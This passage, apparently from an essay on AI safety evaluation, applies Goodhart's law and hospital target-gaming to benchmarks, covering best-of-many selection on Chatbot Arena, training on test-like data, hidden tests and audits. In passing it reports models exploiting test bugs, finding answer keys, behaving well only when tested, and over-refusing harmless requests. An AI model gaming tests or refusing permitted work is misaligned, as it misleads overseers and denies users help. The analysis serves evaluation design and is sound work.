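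The targets' overall harm is less clear. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* describes a study of English hospitals between 2002 and 2007 that found no evidence of harmful side effects from the four-hour target. But that study looked only at deaths and admissions, and national totals might have hidden hospitals that gamed the target in different ways. Patients' reports also cast doubt on the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they were.

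Although metrics can be gamed, publishing them can also make organizations try harder to improve. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure nobody has any reason to game will probably be too weak to improve anything. They cite an experiment in which researchers published quality ratings of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, sent a second group of hospitals private ratings and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals with published ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers were worried about reputation; they didn't expect to lose patients, and later data showed that they hadn't. A published safety score might influence AI developers in the same way, even if few customers read it.

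### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The table applies them to an invented refusal benchmark.

| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
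| Regressional | The score and the goal are imperfectly related, so the highest scores are partly luck | A developer tests ten similar versions and releases the top scorer |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Raising refusals from 60% to 90% makes a model safer, but at 100% it also refuses questions about first aid |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Safer models tend to add warnings, so a developer trains its model to add warnings to harmful answers |
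| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the score | A developer trains on the test items, or a model finds the answer key |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is often not the best player. This regressional problem is the easiest to correct, because a statistician can discount high scores. If random error accounts for half the variance in scores, and both the error and true safety are normally distributed, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points safer than average.

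Rare, large errors in a metric are more dangerous than frequent, small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, a higher M still tends to mean a higher G. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of G, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. A company that chose the model with the highest score would then do worse than one that chose a model with a good but lower score. This could happen with a safety test if a trick earned a few models nearly full marks.

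*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal mechanism. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a program that scores answers during training may learn to favour length. The model then learns to write longer answers that are no better. The experiments didn't cover adversarial manipulation, because models at the time weren't capable of it. That has changed. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model exploited bugs in the tests.

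Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom, such as a high score for a model that later misbehaves, isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters because a second test on new items will expose a lucky score but may not expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

### The luckiest of ten

The regressional effect grows with the number of versions a developer tests. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model and reports only the highest score. Each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. Each error has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance that all ten are below it is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The highest score is therefore at least 1.5 standard deviations too high about half the time, and 1.54 too high on average. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations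 with two versions and about 2 with 27.

For example, if a developer tests ten versions that each have a true pass rate of 90%, using a separate random set of 500 items for each, the standard deviation of each score is 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 92%. The excess is smaller if all ten versions are tested on the same items, because their scores then share part of the error. On a new test, the winner's expected score would be 90%.

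In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best score. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in early 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They couldn't see the private scores, so they could establish that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky score, but not how much it gained.

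To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by keeping only its best score. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but those gains depended on an assumed spread among the versions, and some came from picking versions that really were better.

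A rough calculation suggests that the effect was modest but not negligible. The identical copies' scores had uncertainty intervals of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this excess.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena has since adopted a partial remedy. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 keeps a privately tested model's score preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes, but developers may still test several private versions without publishing every result.

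### What is known about safety scores

Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, so its problems don't prove that developers game safety tests. A developer that meets a safety target may have made its model safer. But, adapting a distinction that Bevan and Hood draw for hospitals, an outsider who sees only the score can't rule out three other explanations:

- the developer neglected something that the test doesn't measure;
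- the model meets the target in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by refusing harmless requests too;
- the developer, or the model, manipulated the result.

The evidence for such effects in AI safety is uneven, as the table shows.

| Possible effect | What researchers have shown | What remains a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models to refuse too much | Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones | Developers accept needless refusals in order to raise a benchmark score |
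| Developers test mainly for the scored risks | Most safety benchmarks cover only risks that their designers listed in advance | Headline metrics have drawn effort away from other risks |
| Training resembles the tests | Training on data similar to a test's can raise the score much more than performance elsewhere | Safety training has mainly taught current models to do well on alignment tests |

The link between refusal and over-refusal comes from comparing models, so it doesn't show why any developer made its model strict. A company might have wanted to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity rather than score well on a benchmark. To show that the metric made a model stricter, researchers would need to know what the company was trying to improve, or compare its models before and after it adopted the metric.

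When any failed test can block a release, staff have a reason to keep testing narrow by opposing new tests, but nobody seems to have counted how many useful tests companies rejected for this reason. The hospital that delayed follow-up appointments shows that the effect can be serious, but not how common it is among AI developers, who may also run many tests they never publish.

Of the ways developers can respond to a metric, training on data that resembles the test has the best experimental evidence, though that evidence isn't about safety. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed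 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. It is still good evidence that a developer can raise a score substantially by training on data similar to the test.

On safety, Cotra says only that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks. It is reasonable to suspect that it has, but this is not a finding.

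A developer could test whether a gain on a public benchmark reflects a real improvement by measuring the same property with a private benchmark as well, before and after a round of training. If the model's score rises from 80% to 96% on the public benchmark but from 80% to 84% on the private one, 12 of the 16 points probably reflect something specific to the public test, provided the two tests are equally hard and neither is close to its ceiling. Comparing the scores only after training would be less informative, because the private test might have been harder all along.

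### Hidden and rotating tests

Keeping test items secret, as MLCommons does with half its prompts, makes it harder for a developer to train on them. But the secrecy may not last, because a developer that runs its own model online receives every prompt a tester sends it. According to Singh and colleagues, developers who connect their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts in this way. A tester can avoid this by running the model on a computer the developer can't monitor, if the developer agrees to hand the model over.

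Developers can train for the general style of a test even when its items stay secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines evaluators who hide part or all of their methods, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. Hiding items also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't notice that a supposedly harmful prompt is innocuous if they can't read it, so an independent auditor should check a sample of the hidden items.

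Rotating the items limits the damage from leaks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite LiveBench, a capability benchmark that draws on recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen the material in training. The main drawback, besides the work of writing new items, is that scores from different years become harder to compare. If a model passes 90% of this year's items and its predecessor passed 85% of last year's, the new items may be easier. The tester can run both models on the new items, if the old model is still available, or reuse some secret items in every edition to make the scores comparable.

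Bevan and Hood recommend making monitoring partly unpredictable. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them. The rules for choosing what to check can be public even if the choice isn't.

### Disclosing every run

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. If a safety benchmark had the same rules, readers could see when a score was the best of ten and discount it by up to 1.5 standard deviations. They would discount it less if the versions really differed, because the best score would then partly reflect a better model.

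Developers might test less if they had to publish every bad result. Engineers run safety tests many times during training to find faults, and a company might delay testing until it was confident of a good result. Private testing can also help developers find their best models, as LMArena argues. Instead of publishing every run, a company could treat its internal runs as practice and register one official test in advance, on new items, for the version it intends to release. This removes the selection effect without making every early failure public. But it doesn't help if the company can quietly withdraw from the official test when the result is bad, so someone else should hold the register and publish any missing results.

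Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers fix the number of attack attempts in advance and report the results for that number. Otherwise, a developer could stop testing as soon as the results looked good.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

A regulator could also prepare several measures and choose one at random after the developer has finished the model. If refusals and permissions each had a 50% chance of being scored, the safety team in the example would have a reason to work on both. The company should know the possible measures and their probabilities in advance, but an outside body should make the draw, because a company allowed to choose could again pick the most flattering result.

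Basing a release decision on one randomly drawn test has a serious drawback, because a model can pass by luck. Suppose the invented Model A must score at least 0.80 on one of its four tests, drawn at random. It would fail only on the audit, so it would have a three in four chance of passing. To prevent this for severe risks, the regulator should run every test and use chance only to choose the items, scenarios or date, although maintaining all the tests costs more.

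Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem by itself. Bevan and Hood note that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent significant distortion if they leave out important parts of the job. For example, choosing at random from ten refusal tests would still give developers no reason to work on permissions.

### Checking the score against real incidents

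The most direct check is whether the harm falls when the score improves. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse as well as how fast the ambulance arrives. If reported response times improved but the number of patients regaining a pulse did not rise, someone should ask how the service achieved its times. An AI company could similarly compare its refusal score with confirmed cases of people using its model for fraud or hacking.

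Incidents give slow feedback, because someone has to suffer harm before the company learns anything. They may also be too rare to show whether a change worked. Suppose a company has four serious incidents a year on average and then halves the underlying rate. It still has a 14% chance of having four or more the following year. If the number of users doubles in the meantime, the expected number of incidents won't fall. For catastrophic harms, the company can't wait for incidents and has to look at near misses, such as attempts that a filter stopped.

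An incident count can become a target too. Companies could record fewer incidents by defining them more narrowly or making them harder to report, much as ambulance services differed in what they called life-threatening. Auditors therefore need to examine the original records, including complaints and logs that the company didn't classify as incidents. This takes time and may expose users' private conversations, so the auditors would need strict confidentiality rules.

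One warning doesn't necessarily stop the gaming. Wiltshire's ambulance service was among the worst offenders in a 2003 inspectors' report on altered response times. An audit later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits as well as statistical checks, partly because staff often know about problems that don't appear in the data. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit.
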